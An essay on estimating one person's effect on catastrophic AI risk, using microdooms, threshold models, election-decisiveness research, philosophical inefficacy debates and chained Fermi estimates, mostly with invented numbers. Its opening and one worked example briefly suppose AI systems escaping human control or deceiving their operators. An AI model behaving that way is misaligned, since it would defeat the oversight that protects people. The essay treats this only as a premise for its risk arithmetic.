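# How Much One Person's Career or Outreach Can Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk

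## The question and the units it is measured in

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm. Many people in the field fear that highly capable AI systems might escape human control, or that a small group might use them to seize power permanently. Either could end in human extinction or something about as bad. Because the field is small, people who share these fears tend to ask how much the risk would fall if they joined.

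The question comes up in ordinary decisions. A student close to a degree in computer science can apply to a safety research group or take a better-paid job elsewhere. An expert invited onto a podcast can spend an afternoon talking about AI risk or decline. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz asked Ben Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, how people who do not yet work on AI might change careers to help. One can ask how much safer those career changes would make people, and how much safer the interview itself made them.

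People often confuse the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that all the world's safety work prevents it, and how much one person changes the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if nobody worked on safety and is 8% with the present field at work. A student can't tell from the 8% alone whether the work helps. The field as a whole reduces the risk by two percentage points. One could also state this as a one-in-five chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, which sounds much larger but is the same estimate. If 1,100 people share the credit equally, each accounts for a reduction of about 18 in a million.

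A high probability of catastrophe does not imply that one person can do much to reduce it. Somebody who puts catastrophe at 90% because the problem looks insoluble should expect almost nothing from one more researcher. Optimism about the field does not imply a large individual effect either. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that promising research and policy could make the difference between beneficial AI and an existential catastrophe. That claim is about the combined effort, and it could be right even if no single career in the field made any visible difference.

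### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks by scope and severity. It reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, which excludes the death of one person or the genocide of one people. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted alongside Bostrom's in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, is risks that "threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential". Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on a fall in expected value. It suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that the two are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

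"Catastrophe" alone is a looser term than "existential catastrophe." *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, gives two thresholds in use for a global catastrophe. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. An AI accident that killed 10 million people would meet only the first threshold and would not be an existential catastrophe. Numerical estimates of one person's impact are nearly always about existential catastrophe.

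The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An action with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of 10 lives.

Average impact is the field's total effect divided by the number of people in it, which gives the 18 millionths above. Marginal impact is the difference made by one more unit of effort, given the effort already there, and it is the more relevant figure for a newcomer. The two can differ widely. For instance, if the field's effect grew with the square root of its size, four times the staff would do only twice the good, and the next worker would add about 9 millionths, half the average.

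Counterfactual impact is the value of the world with an action minus the value of the world without it. Suppose a research group has one vacancy and two good applicants. The one who gets the job may do excellent work, but if that person hadn't applied, the other would have done the job, perhaps nearly as well. The counterfactual impact of applying is the difference in value between the two applicants' work in that job, plus the value of whatever the rejected applicant does instead. It can also be negative, because some well-meant work raises the risk.

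An action is decisive, or pivotal, if the outcome would have been different without it. Almost nobody who joins a field of a thousand people can expect to be decisive. But even a small chance of being decisive can have considerable expected value when the stakes are large, which is why people measure such chances in millionths.

Much of this vocabulary entered the discussion through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how a given amount of time or money can help others most. Its adherents compare actions at the margin because each person controls only their own work and donations, not the world's total spending on a problem. How much one more year of work or one more donation achieves depends on the effort already in place.

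When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would turn its efforts to AI, a reader objected that people also need to keep working against nuclear war, pandemics and present suffering. The organisation agreed that such work remained extremely valuable, and said its claim was only about where its own next efforts would do the most good. That is a claim about the margin, and it is compatible with thinking that the other causes matter enormously in total.

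### The microdoom

Some writers on AI safety measure very small changes in risk in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The average worker in the invented example above averts 18 microdooms.

About 8 billion people are alive, and a millionth of 8 billion is 8,000, so averting one microdoom saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. That figure is an average, because the action has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody and otherwise does not change who survives.

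With this conversion, even conservative assumptions produce large figures. The 18 microdooms in the example come to about 145,000 lives for one person's share of the work. Several people have published models that estimate this number for real careers, and critics suspect that the reasoning is a Pascal's mugging, a demand to sacrifice something for an extremely small chance of an enormous payoff. It helps to know what the conversion leaves out before judging either the models or the criticism.

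Converting microdooms to deaths treats every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone alive. But the definition of existential catastrophe also covers a world in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future, and 8,000 deaths per microdoom is the wrong figure for that case. The conversion also leaves out everyone not yet born. People who care about future generations will think 8,000 is far too low, and they disagree by many orders of magnitude about how many future people there might be. This is a reason to keep the microdoom as the unit, because two people with very different views of the long-term future can still agree that a piece of work averts three microdooms.

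A microdoom is measured against the total risk of catastrophe over all time, but most safety work aims to reduce the risk over the next decade or two. Suppose a researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe this decade by one in a million, but humanity still faces a 90% chance of catastrophe later if it gets through the decade. The total risk then falls by only a tenth of a microdoom, because nine times out of ten a catastrophe happens later anyway. Two people who agree about what a piece of research achieves can therefore disagree tenfold about its microdooms if one expects the danger to pass and the other does not. Delaying a catastrophe also benefits people alive now, which microdooms don't measure.

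### What one person might do

The actions that people compare are meant to reduce the risk in quite different ways. The options in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* include research on how to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously, work on how governments and companies make decisions about AI, recruiting and training other workers, information security, and elected office.

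Technical research has the most direct route to reducing risk. A researcher finds a method for detecting or preventing dangerous behaviour, and a developer builds it into a powerful system that would otherwise have done great harm. Policy work goes through institutions. An adviser or official drafts a rule, a government or company adopts and enforces it, and developers then take fewer risks. Advocates campaign and lobby for the same decisions from outside, so their effect depends on others' willingness to act.

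Communication works indirectly. Podcasts, videos and articles change what some people believe, and a few of those people may later vote, work, give or govern differently. 80,000 Hours included its podcast and video programme in its plan for 2025 as a way to help people understand the main debates and to dispel misconceptions. Someone who recruits two good researchers who would otherwise have stayed away may do more than they would by becoming a researcher themselves. Donors can fund any of these activities, and what a donor adds depends on whether the organisation would have found the money elsewhere.

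The effect of each of these routes can be measured as a change in the probability of catastrophe, so a podcast can be compared with a research career, though not necessarily reliably. Longer routes have more steps that can fail, but also more ways to reach large numbers of people.

### How many people already do it

Both average and marginal impact depend on the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as governance, policy research and advocacy. Its figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

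McAleese searched for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He found 67 active technical organisations with an estimated 604 safety workers. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40; many others have three or four. His fitted curves show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. In 2022 he had projected 484 technical workers for 2025, 120 fewer than his later estimate.

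McAleese's total of 1,100 is probably low. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations known for AI safety, which misses academics who do the work without the label. The list gave the reader's centre 10 people, but he put its technical staff at 18. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said the list overcounted his centre, giving it 25 people when perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The Berkeley reader expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely because universities do so much machine-learning research.

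The figures for 2026 are rougher. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimated that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. Asked about misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), Todd was fairly confident that the number was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) thought the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If McAleese's growth rates held for another year, his method would give about 1,400 people by September 2026.

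These figures disagree partly because they define the field differently. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It estimated that another 800 worked in complementary roles, but was very uncertain about that number. Including the second group triples the size of the field, which changes an estimate of average impact by a factor of about three. That is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself.

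### How likely the catastrophe is

Writers on AI often use P(doom) to mean the probability of an existentially catastrophic outcome from AI, but the exact outcome differs between predictions, as the encyclopedia article *P(doom)* notes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues published in 2023, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe. People still use these figures in calculations in 2026, although all of them predate the AI systems of the last two years.

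A reviewer in The Spectator in 2025 compared making such estimates to "a game of blindfold darts", since no one agrees on how to calculate them. The comparison fairly describes how widely the estimates vary. Anyone who wants an answer in microdooms still has to pick one, and the result changes in proportion. A research programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would avert 38 microdooms on the superforecasters' estimate, or about 300,000 present lives, and 2,500 microdooms on Samotsvety's, or about 20 million.

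## The probability that one contribution decides the outcome

The simplest way to estimate one worker's effect from the effect of a whole field is to assume that averting the catastrophe takes a fixed but unknown amount of safety work, T, measured in workers. The catastrophe happens if the number of people at work, N, is less than T, and is averted otherwise. One more worker raises the total to N + 1, which changes the outcome only if T is more than N and no more than N + 1. For example, if 1,100 people are already at work, one more changes the outcome only if the job takes exactly 1,101. If it takes 900, the catastrophe is averted without the newcomer, and if it takes 9,000, the catastrophe happens even with the newcomer's help.

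Since nobody knows T, the most anyone can do is spread probability over its possible values. Write F(x) for the probability that T is x or less. With N workers the chance of averting the catastrophe is F(N), and with one more it is F(N + 1). The newcomer's chance of being decisive is the difference:

P(decisive) = F(N + 1) − F(N) ≈ f(N)

Here f is the probability density of T, meaning the probability per worker at a given point on the scale. The approximation is good as long as the density barely changes from one worker to the next.

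As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 95% chance that effort makes no difference, either because AI turns out to be safe anyway or because no amount of effort would be enough. In the other 5% of cases, the outcome depends on effort, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20,000 workers. The density is then 0.05 divided by 20,000, so each worker has a 2.5 in a million chance of deciding the outcome. That is 2.5 microdooms, or about 20,000 present lives in expectation.

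The same calculation works with measures of effort less crude than a headcount. *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, an online calculator for safety careers, uses a date as the threshold. In its model, humanity survives if somebody finds a technical solution cheap enough for everyone to adopt before anybody builds a system that would kill us. A worker brings the solution forward slightly, which matters only if the dangerous system would have arrived between the new date and the old one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a career brings the solution forward by an hour, and that the system has a 5% chance of arriving during that year, with every hour equally likely. The chance that it arrives in that hour is 0.05 divided by 8,760, or about 6 in a million.

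### Adding the contributions up

If the workers join one at a time, the first adds F(1) − F(0), the second adds F(2) − F(1), and so on up to the Nth. These contributions add up to F(N) − F(0), the effect of the whole field, because the intermediate terms cancel. In the invented example, 1,100 workers at 2.5 microdooms each reduce the risk by 2,750 microdooms, or about a quarter of a percentage point. At the same rate, a field of 20,000 would reduce it by the full five percentage points.

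The philosopher Allan Gibbard used this sum in 1971 to discuss people who cheat on restrictions meant to protect a gas supply (quoted in Budolfson 2018, *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*). The harm that n cheats do together is the harm the first does alone, plus the harm the second adds, and so on. If the total is a calamity, at least one of the cheats must have done some harm.

The sum also limits the average contribution. A field can lower the probability of catastrophe by at most 100 percentage points, from certain to impossible, so 1,100 workers can average at most a 1 in 1,100 chance of deciding the outcome. If they lower the risk by two points, the average is the 18 in a million from the previous section. A few people can have a much larger chance only if the rest have a smaller one. So one should expect a tiny individual chance in a field of this size, even if the field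 matters a great deal.

We can use the same limit to check other people's claims. A 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive can hold for at most 1,000 workers in a row, because the chances can't add up to more than 100%. If the range is still 0 to 20,000 workers but each worker is credited with 18 microdooms, the chance that the outcome depends on effort must be 36%, rather than the 5% in the example.

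All this depends on counting the contributions in order. The effects of removing each worker alone needn't add up to the field's total effect. If there are 1,100 workers and 900 are enough to avert the catastrophe, no single worker is decisive, although together they averted it. If all 1,100 are needed, every worker is decisive, and dividing the credit requires a separate rule.

### Voting

Elections are the best-studied case of this arithmetic, because a vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly. A US presidential election adds a second condition, since voters choose electors state by state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used the formula

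P(decisive) = P(the state is necessary for an electoral college win) × P(the state's vote is tied, given that it is necessary)

"What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?" estimates the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts made a week beforehand from the latest polls. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. The average for the country was 1 in 60 million.

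Gelman (2016) published new estimates for that year's election, using a forecast by Pierre-Antoine Kremp. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of its electoral votes deciding the election and, if they did, about a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tied vote in the state. Together these gave one New Hampshire vote about a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election. In states where the race was not close, such as Oklahoma and Maryland, the chance was around 1 in a billion or lower. Oklahoma's chance was so much lower than New Hampshire's because the forecast put almost no probability on a tie there. The number of voters can't explain the gap, since Oklahoma casts only about twice as many votes as New Hampshire.

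Theoretical estimates have varied far more. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* compares two from the same model, in which every voter independently chooses a given candidate with the same fixed probability. John Banzhaf set that probability at exactly 50% and found that the chance of casting the deciding vote was about 1 in the square root of the number of voters. Jason Brennan used a figure like 50.5% and got 1 in 10^2,659 for an election the size of the 2004 presidential one. The estimates differ so much because, with so many independent voters, the model puts nearly all the probability on a very narrow range of vote totals, which may be centered on a tie or lie just beside it. Ord says Brennan effectively assumed that the election would be close but not tied, and then found that a tie was unlikely. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million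 voters, came down to a single vote. People who reason about AI can likewise make their estimates too high or too low by being too sure of where the threshold is.

Ord's own method requires only the number of voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p. He assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, so on at least one side of the 50% mark the probability never falls towards the centre. The total probability on that side is at least p. A tie is least likely when this total is spread evenly over the n/2 results on that side, so the chance of a tie is at least 2p/n. This lower bound is 1/n in an even race, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1% chance.

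The bound is weak when the result is nearly certain in advance. In the comments on his post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman pointed out that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, even though the state has roughly 20 million voters. A reader replied that this is consistent with Ord's formula, because the 1/n estimate has to be reduced as the underdog's chances fall.

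Part of Ord's argument carries over to safety work. If, among the cases where effort matters, the distribution of T has a single peak above the present N, the density never falls between 0 and N. The next worker's chance of deciding the outcome is therefore at least the average chance of the workers before them, so someone who thinks the field is still far too small should not expect a newcomer to add less than the average. If the peak lies below N, this is not guaranteed, because T, unlike a vote share, has no upper limit. For instance, a density that falls off as 1/T gives the logarithmic returns that some published career calculations assume.

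Gelman and Ord both argue that one vote can affect the outcome of a real election, though people often object that a very close count goes to recounts and the courts. Recounts make little difference because they replace the sharp threshold with a range of close results, and anywhere in that range one more vote slightly changes the chance of getting a recount, avoiding one or winning it. I think the same reasoning applies to safety research, where nobody believes that the 1,101st worker in particular would decide the outcome. If the threshold is blurred, many workers each change the odds a little, and their total effect is the same as with a sharp threshold.

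Commenting on Gelman's 2016 post, Daniel Lakeland objected that people willing to cheat might push a close result away from a tie. In his illustrative model, this cut the probability of a nearly even split by a factor of about 1,000. Gelman didn't think interference was likely enough to change the swing-state figures much, though he agreed that the 1-in-a-billion figures were speculative. Similarly, if governments stepped in with a large effort whenever AI safety work seemed about to fall slightly short, the outcome would rarely depend on one researcher.

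More can be known about the threshold in voting than in safety work. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) argued in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* that forecasting models can use empirical data to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and they applied this to the chance of casting a decisive vote. But election forecasters have polls and earlier elections to work from. There is no comparable record of civilisations building advanced AI with safety fields of different sizes, so any figure for f(N) is a judgement.

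The two cases also differ in the number of people who benefit per contributor. In an example from The Monkey Cage (2016), a better president is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, so a swing-state vote with a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election is worth $30,000 to the country in expectation. Zach Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* defends voting on similar grounds, provided that the stakes per citizen are at least twice the cost of voting and the chance of a decisive vote is not too small. Voters and beneficiaries are roughly the same people in an election, so a chance of about 1/n multiplied by a benefit to n people is roughly one person's benefit. AI safety has about 1,100 workers, by McAleese's count, and 8 billion beneficiaries, so a 2.5 in a million chance of deciding the outcome can be worth 20,000 lives in expectation.

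### Outcomes that are already settled

An outcome is overdetermined if it would have happened even if any one of its causes had been absent. An election result in a safe state like Oklahoma is overdetermined, and so is a catastrophe that 20,000 researchers couldn't prevent.

*Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a set of slides by Garfinkel from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three scenarios. Whatever people do, things go well in a bumper scenario and badly in a waterfall scenario. In a tightrope scenario, disaster is possible, but a plausible level of protection would prevent it. In the threshold model, T is trivially low in the bumper scenario, out of reach in the waterfall scenario and within reach in the tightrope scenario. Garfinkel advises people who work on these risks to mostly "condition" on being in a tightrope scenario, which means planning as if they knew they were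 in one.

It is usually sound to assume a tightrope when choosing between two safety projects. Suppose one project is worth two average workers and another is worth one. In the invented example, the first averts 5 microdooms and the second averts 2.5. Assuming a tightrope, they avert 100 and 50. The first project is twice as good either way, because the 5% chance of being on the tightrope scales both figures equally.

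The trouble starts when somebody quotes the 50 as an estimate of impact. The full formula is

P(decisive) = P(tightrope) × P(decisive, given a tightrope)

and leaving out the first factor inflates the example twentyfold, from 20,000 expected lives to 400,000. It is the mistake a New Hampshire voter would make by quoting the 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie and forgetting the 4%. The missing factor matters as soon as the alternative lies outside the field. A student who is comparing safety research with work against malaria has to put the 5% back, since the malaria work helps people in all three scenarios.

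Even inside the field, the advice has exceptions. One arises when two projects help in different tightrope scenarios. If a research programme helps only where the technical problem is fairly easy, and a treaty helps only where it is very hard, choosing between them requires estimating how likely each situation is. Another arises when a project has side effects. A long pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe in a tightrope scenario, but in a bumper scenario it would only delay the benefits, and someone who plans only for the tightrope would overlook that delay.

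Individual effort can decide the outcome even if the future is already fixed, though some people argue that a fixed future makes such effort pointless. Determinism is a weaker claim than overdetermination because it doesn't imply that the outcome would be the same without a given person's work. Suppose the universe is fully deterministic, T is 1,101, and 1,100 other people are at work. One more worker makes the difference between catastrophe and survival, even though physics also fixed that person's decision to join. The probabilities here describe what people know about T, so they don't require T itself to be random.

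### Whether the average is a fair guide

Philosophers have argued about the same calculation for decades, mostly using chickens as the example. Much of the debate goes back to "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to credit each participant with an equal share of what a group achieves. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) illustrates this with a case like Parfit's, in which five people together save 25 lives but four would have been enough. Equal shares credit each person with five lives, which would seem to justify the fifth person in staying with the group when he could have saved somebody else, who then dies. Another mistake Parfit identifies is to ignore very small chances of very large effects, and voting is one of his examples.

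Kagan's paper defends consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. The difficulty is that buying one chicken seems to have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, although all the purchases together plainly do. Kagan replies that some purchases are triggers. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in every 25 then triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, which is an expected effect of one chicken. In general, if n acts together cause a harm B and each is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected harm of each act is B/n, which is also the average harm per act. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross had already argued similarly.

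This works only where there are triggers. Kagan contrasts such cases with a torture machine, adapted from Parfit, that has a thousand switches, each adding too little current for the victim to feel. The expected effect of one switch can't be calculated by multiplying a small chance by a large effect, because no switch has such a chance. According to Budolfson, Julia Nefsky has raised important objections to the claim that all collective problems involve thresholds. I find it hard to see how extinction could lack one. If people die out with no safety workers and survive with 20,000, and the workers join one at a time, somebody's arrival has to change the result. A permanent loss of control over the future is vaguer, so Nefsky's objections have more force there.

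Budolfson accepts that production changes only at certain thresholds, but disputes that each purchase has a 1/n chance of triggering a change. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, or one shirt in expectation. But given Richard's sales record, this month's sales have almost no chance of landing exactly on the threshold, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers, such as meat that passes its date and goes to a dog food plant. He compares these supply chains to an election in which one candidate is known to have a solid lead.

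Both philosophers could accept the formula P(decisive) ≈ f(N). Kagan claims the 1 in 25 chance only for a customer with no special information about the count, and Budolfson replies that people usually do have some. Norcross has since argued that such objections don't undermine the expected-utility calculations. I think Budolfson is right about Richard and less clearly right about butchers. Richard's buffer is fixed and everyone knows its size. A butcher who sells fewer chickens for several weeks will probably keep a smaller reserve, so his buffer makes the trigger harder to detect but doesn't remove it.

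*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, raises another objection to the buffer argument. A buffer so large that one person has no reason to act may leave the whole group with no reason either. For example, five hundred extra customers would still not push Richard past 18,000. If a group would probably get through the buffer, the amounts that each member in turn adds to that probability must sum to the total, so they can't all be negligible.

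Budolfson's argument is stronger for AI than for the chicken cases. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* ("Can consequentialists deal with overdetermination?"), distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. Kagan's butcher has a periodic threshold, so no customer is more than 24 sales away from the next order. Extinction has a singular threshold because it happens at most once, and nothing guarantees that the present effort is near it. There may be smaller thresholds on the way, such as the last vote a safety bill needs, but crossing one would only partly change the final risk.

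Averages can also mislead in the other direction. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses campaigns whose benefits are "lumpy", arriving all at once when enough people have changed their behaviour. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A donor who judged a campaign against it by the results of the last donation would have seen no benefit until just before the campaign succeeded. Côté and Steuwer conclude that when nobody knows the tipping point, past returns are a poor guide to future ones and a reliable estimate is usually not possible.

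To see the effect of a buffer in the invented example, suppose new evidence rules out any threshold below 5,000 workers. The 5% now spreads over 15,000 values, so the density is zero at 1,100 workers and 3.3 in a million above 5,000. If the field stays at its present size, a newcomer has no chance of being decisive. If it grows to 8,000 by the time the outcome is settled, someone who joins today makes the final total 8,001 and has a 3.3 in a million chance of being decisive. The relevant N is the size of the field when the danger arrives, which could be much larger than today's headcount at McAleese's growth rates of 20 to 30% a year.

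## Multiplying the steps between an action and a safer world

The threshold model starts from the effect of a whole field and asks how much one more worker adds. One can also start from a single piece of work and list everything that has to go right before it prevents a catastrophe. A research result prevents nothing if it is wrong, or if no developer ever hears of it. The chance that it matters is the chance that every step succeeds:

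P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

This is a basic rule of probability and holds for any set of events. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough figure made by multiplying several guessed quantities.

### One research result

Suppose a researcher works on a method for detecting when an AI system is deceiving its operators. All the inputs below are invented.

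| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct and useful | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nobody else would find it in time | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A leading developer notices it | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Developers use it in the systems that matter | 0.2 | 0.0012 |
| Those systems would otherwise have failed catastrophically in the way it prevents | 0.01 | 0.000012 |

The product is 12 in a million, or 12 microdooms, which equals about 96,000 present lives in expectation. A podcast episode has a similar chain, with listeners and their decisions in place of developers.

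The second step makes the estimate counterfactual. The last step has the smallest probability and is also the easiest to misread. Preventing one kind of failure helps only if the system would not have failed catastrophically in another way soon afterwards. If half of the prevented catastrophes would happen anyway, the estimate falls to 6 in a million.

The words "given the earlier steps" affect the estimate substantially. Suppose a fifth of results are correct and useful, and developers notice 30% of those and none of the others. They then notice 6% of all results. Entering 0.06 rather than 0.3 in the third row counts the risk of being wrong twice, and gives 2.4 in a million instead of 12.

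Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower a probability. Developers who adopt safety methods from outside are probably more careful than average, so their systems are less likely to fail catastrophically. If 0.01 is right for the average developer, it is too high for the ones who would use the result.

### How errors multiply

If every input in the table is twice what it should be, the right answer is 32 times smaller, or about 0.4 in a million. If every input is half what it should be, the right answer is 384 in a million. These answers differ by a factor of about 1,000, even though no input is off by more than a factor of two.

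The product reaches either end only if all five guesses are wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. If each guess is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of 4.7 (two to the power of the square root of five). That gives a likely range of about 2.5 to 57 in a million.

However, the errors don't average out to 12. Suppose each true value is equally likely to be half or double the figure in the table. Each then averages 1.25 times its figure. If the five steps are independent, their product averages 1.25 to the fifth power, or about 3, times the product of the figures in the table.

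A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios, gives nearly the same answer. If the standard deviation of each step is a factor of two, then

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2), where σ² = 5 × (ln 2)² ≈ 2.4

which comes to about 3.3. The median of the research chain is still 12 in a million, but the mean is about 40. This is only an approximation, because a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.3 has a 4% chance of exceeding 1, which no probability can do.

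Expected value calculations should use the mean. Someone who thinks a chance is equally likely to be 2 or 200 in a million should act as if it were 101 in a million. But the correction applies only to inputs that are medians. If the 0.2 in the first row is somebody's overall probability that the result is correct and useful, it already accounts for the uncertainty, and multiplying by 3.3 would count that uncertainty twice.

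*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines how much this skew can matter. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven quantities, such as the fraction of stars with planets, usually with a single best guess for each. In a simplified example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the midpoints multiply to 1 in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an average of 100 inhabited stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy looks negligible. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The mean was still 100, but a few draws with very high counts accounted for much of it, and the median was only about 9.

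They then drew each of the seven real quantities at random from the values that scientists had published. The resulting number of civilisations had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million. A career estimate with very uncertain inputs can be skewed in the same way. The true figure will then probably be well below the mean, even if the mean is correct.

If the errors have a common cause, the gap widens further. Suppose that either all five inputs in the research chain should be halved or all five doubled, with equal probability. The answer is either 0.4 or 384 in a million, and the mean is 192. This is 16 times the figure in the table, compared with 3 times when the errors are independent. One plausible common cause is that leading developers listen to outsiders more than the researcher supposes, which would make them more likely both to notice the result and to use it.

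### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get answers that are much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the election site FiveThirtyEight, that gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. In August 2015, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts, Silver outlined "six stages of doom" that Trump's campaign would face. He gave Trump an even chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to 1 in 64.

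In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that people multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones and overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Yudkowsky didn't think overlooked routes had played a critical part in Silver's forecast.

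He suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, without imagining how that view would change if Trump had already won the earlier ones. A candidate who survives four stages has shown that his support is not a passing fad, which should raise his chances in the fifth. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had also lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him.

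The research chain has the same problem if its errors share a cause. If it is equally likely that all the inputs should be halved or that all should be doubled, a correct and useful result is four times as likely in the favourable case, where they are doubled. After that first success, the favourable case has a probability of 80%, so the input for the second step should rise from its middle value of 0.1 to 0.17. By the fifth step the favourable case is almost certain, and the right input is very nearly 0.02, twice the middle value. Multiplying the five updated probabilities gives 192 in a million, the same as averaging the two cases directly. In practice it is hard to update this far on an imagined success.

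Trump's victory alone can't show that Silver's 2% forecast was bad, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as writing that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Using a 70% chance at each of the six stages, instead of 50%, raises the overall chance from 1.6% to 12%. Silver was giving Trump about a 12% chance in early January, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. So a fairly modest error at each stage was enough to make the result more than seven times too low.

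Silver blamed the lack of a formal statistical model. He had turned his own hunches into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and there was too little data for anything better. This partly defends multiplication, since bad inputs would have spoiled another method as well. But people who estimate the value of safety research have even less data, so the problem of bad inputs applies to them too.

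Adding steps lowers the answer when people are reluctant to give any step a high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% gets at most 33% from five steps, 11% from ten and 1% from twenty. In the research chain, one could split "a leading developer notices it" into four stages: an employee comes across the paper, reads it, understands it and tells an influential colleague. If each stage gets a probability of 0.5, their product is about 0.06, compared with the original input of 0.3. The final answer drops from 12 to 2.5 in a million, although nothing about the world has changed.

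*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains one of the best-known long chains of probabilities about AI. It estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and lists ten requirements. The first five include new algorithms, cheap robots and a running cost below $25 an hour. The other five are that regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions don't delay progress. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

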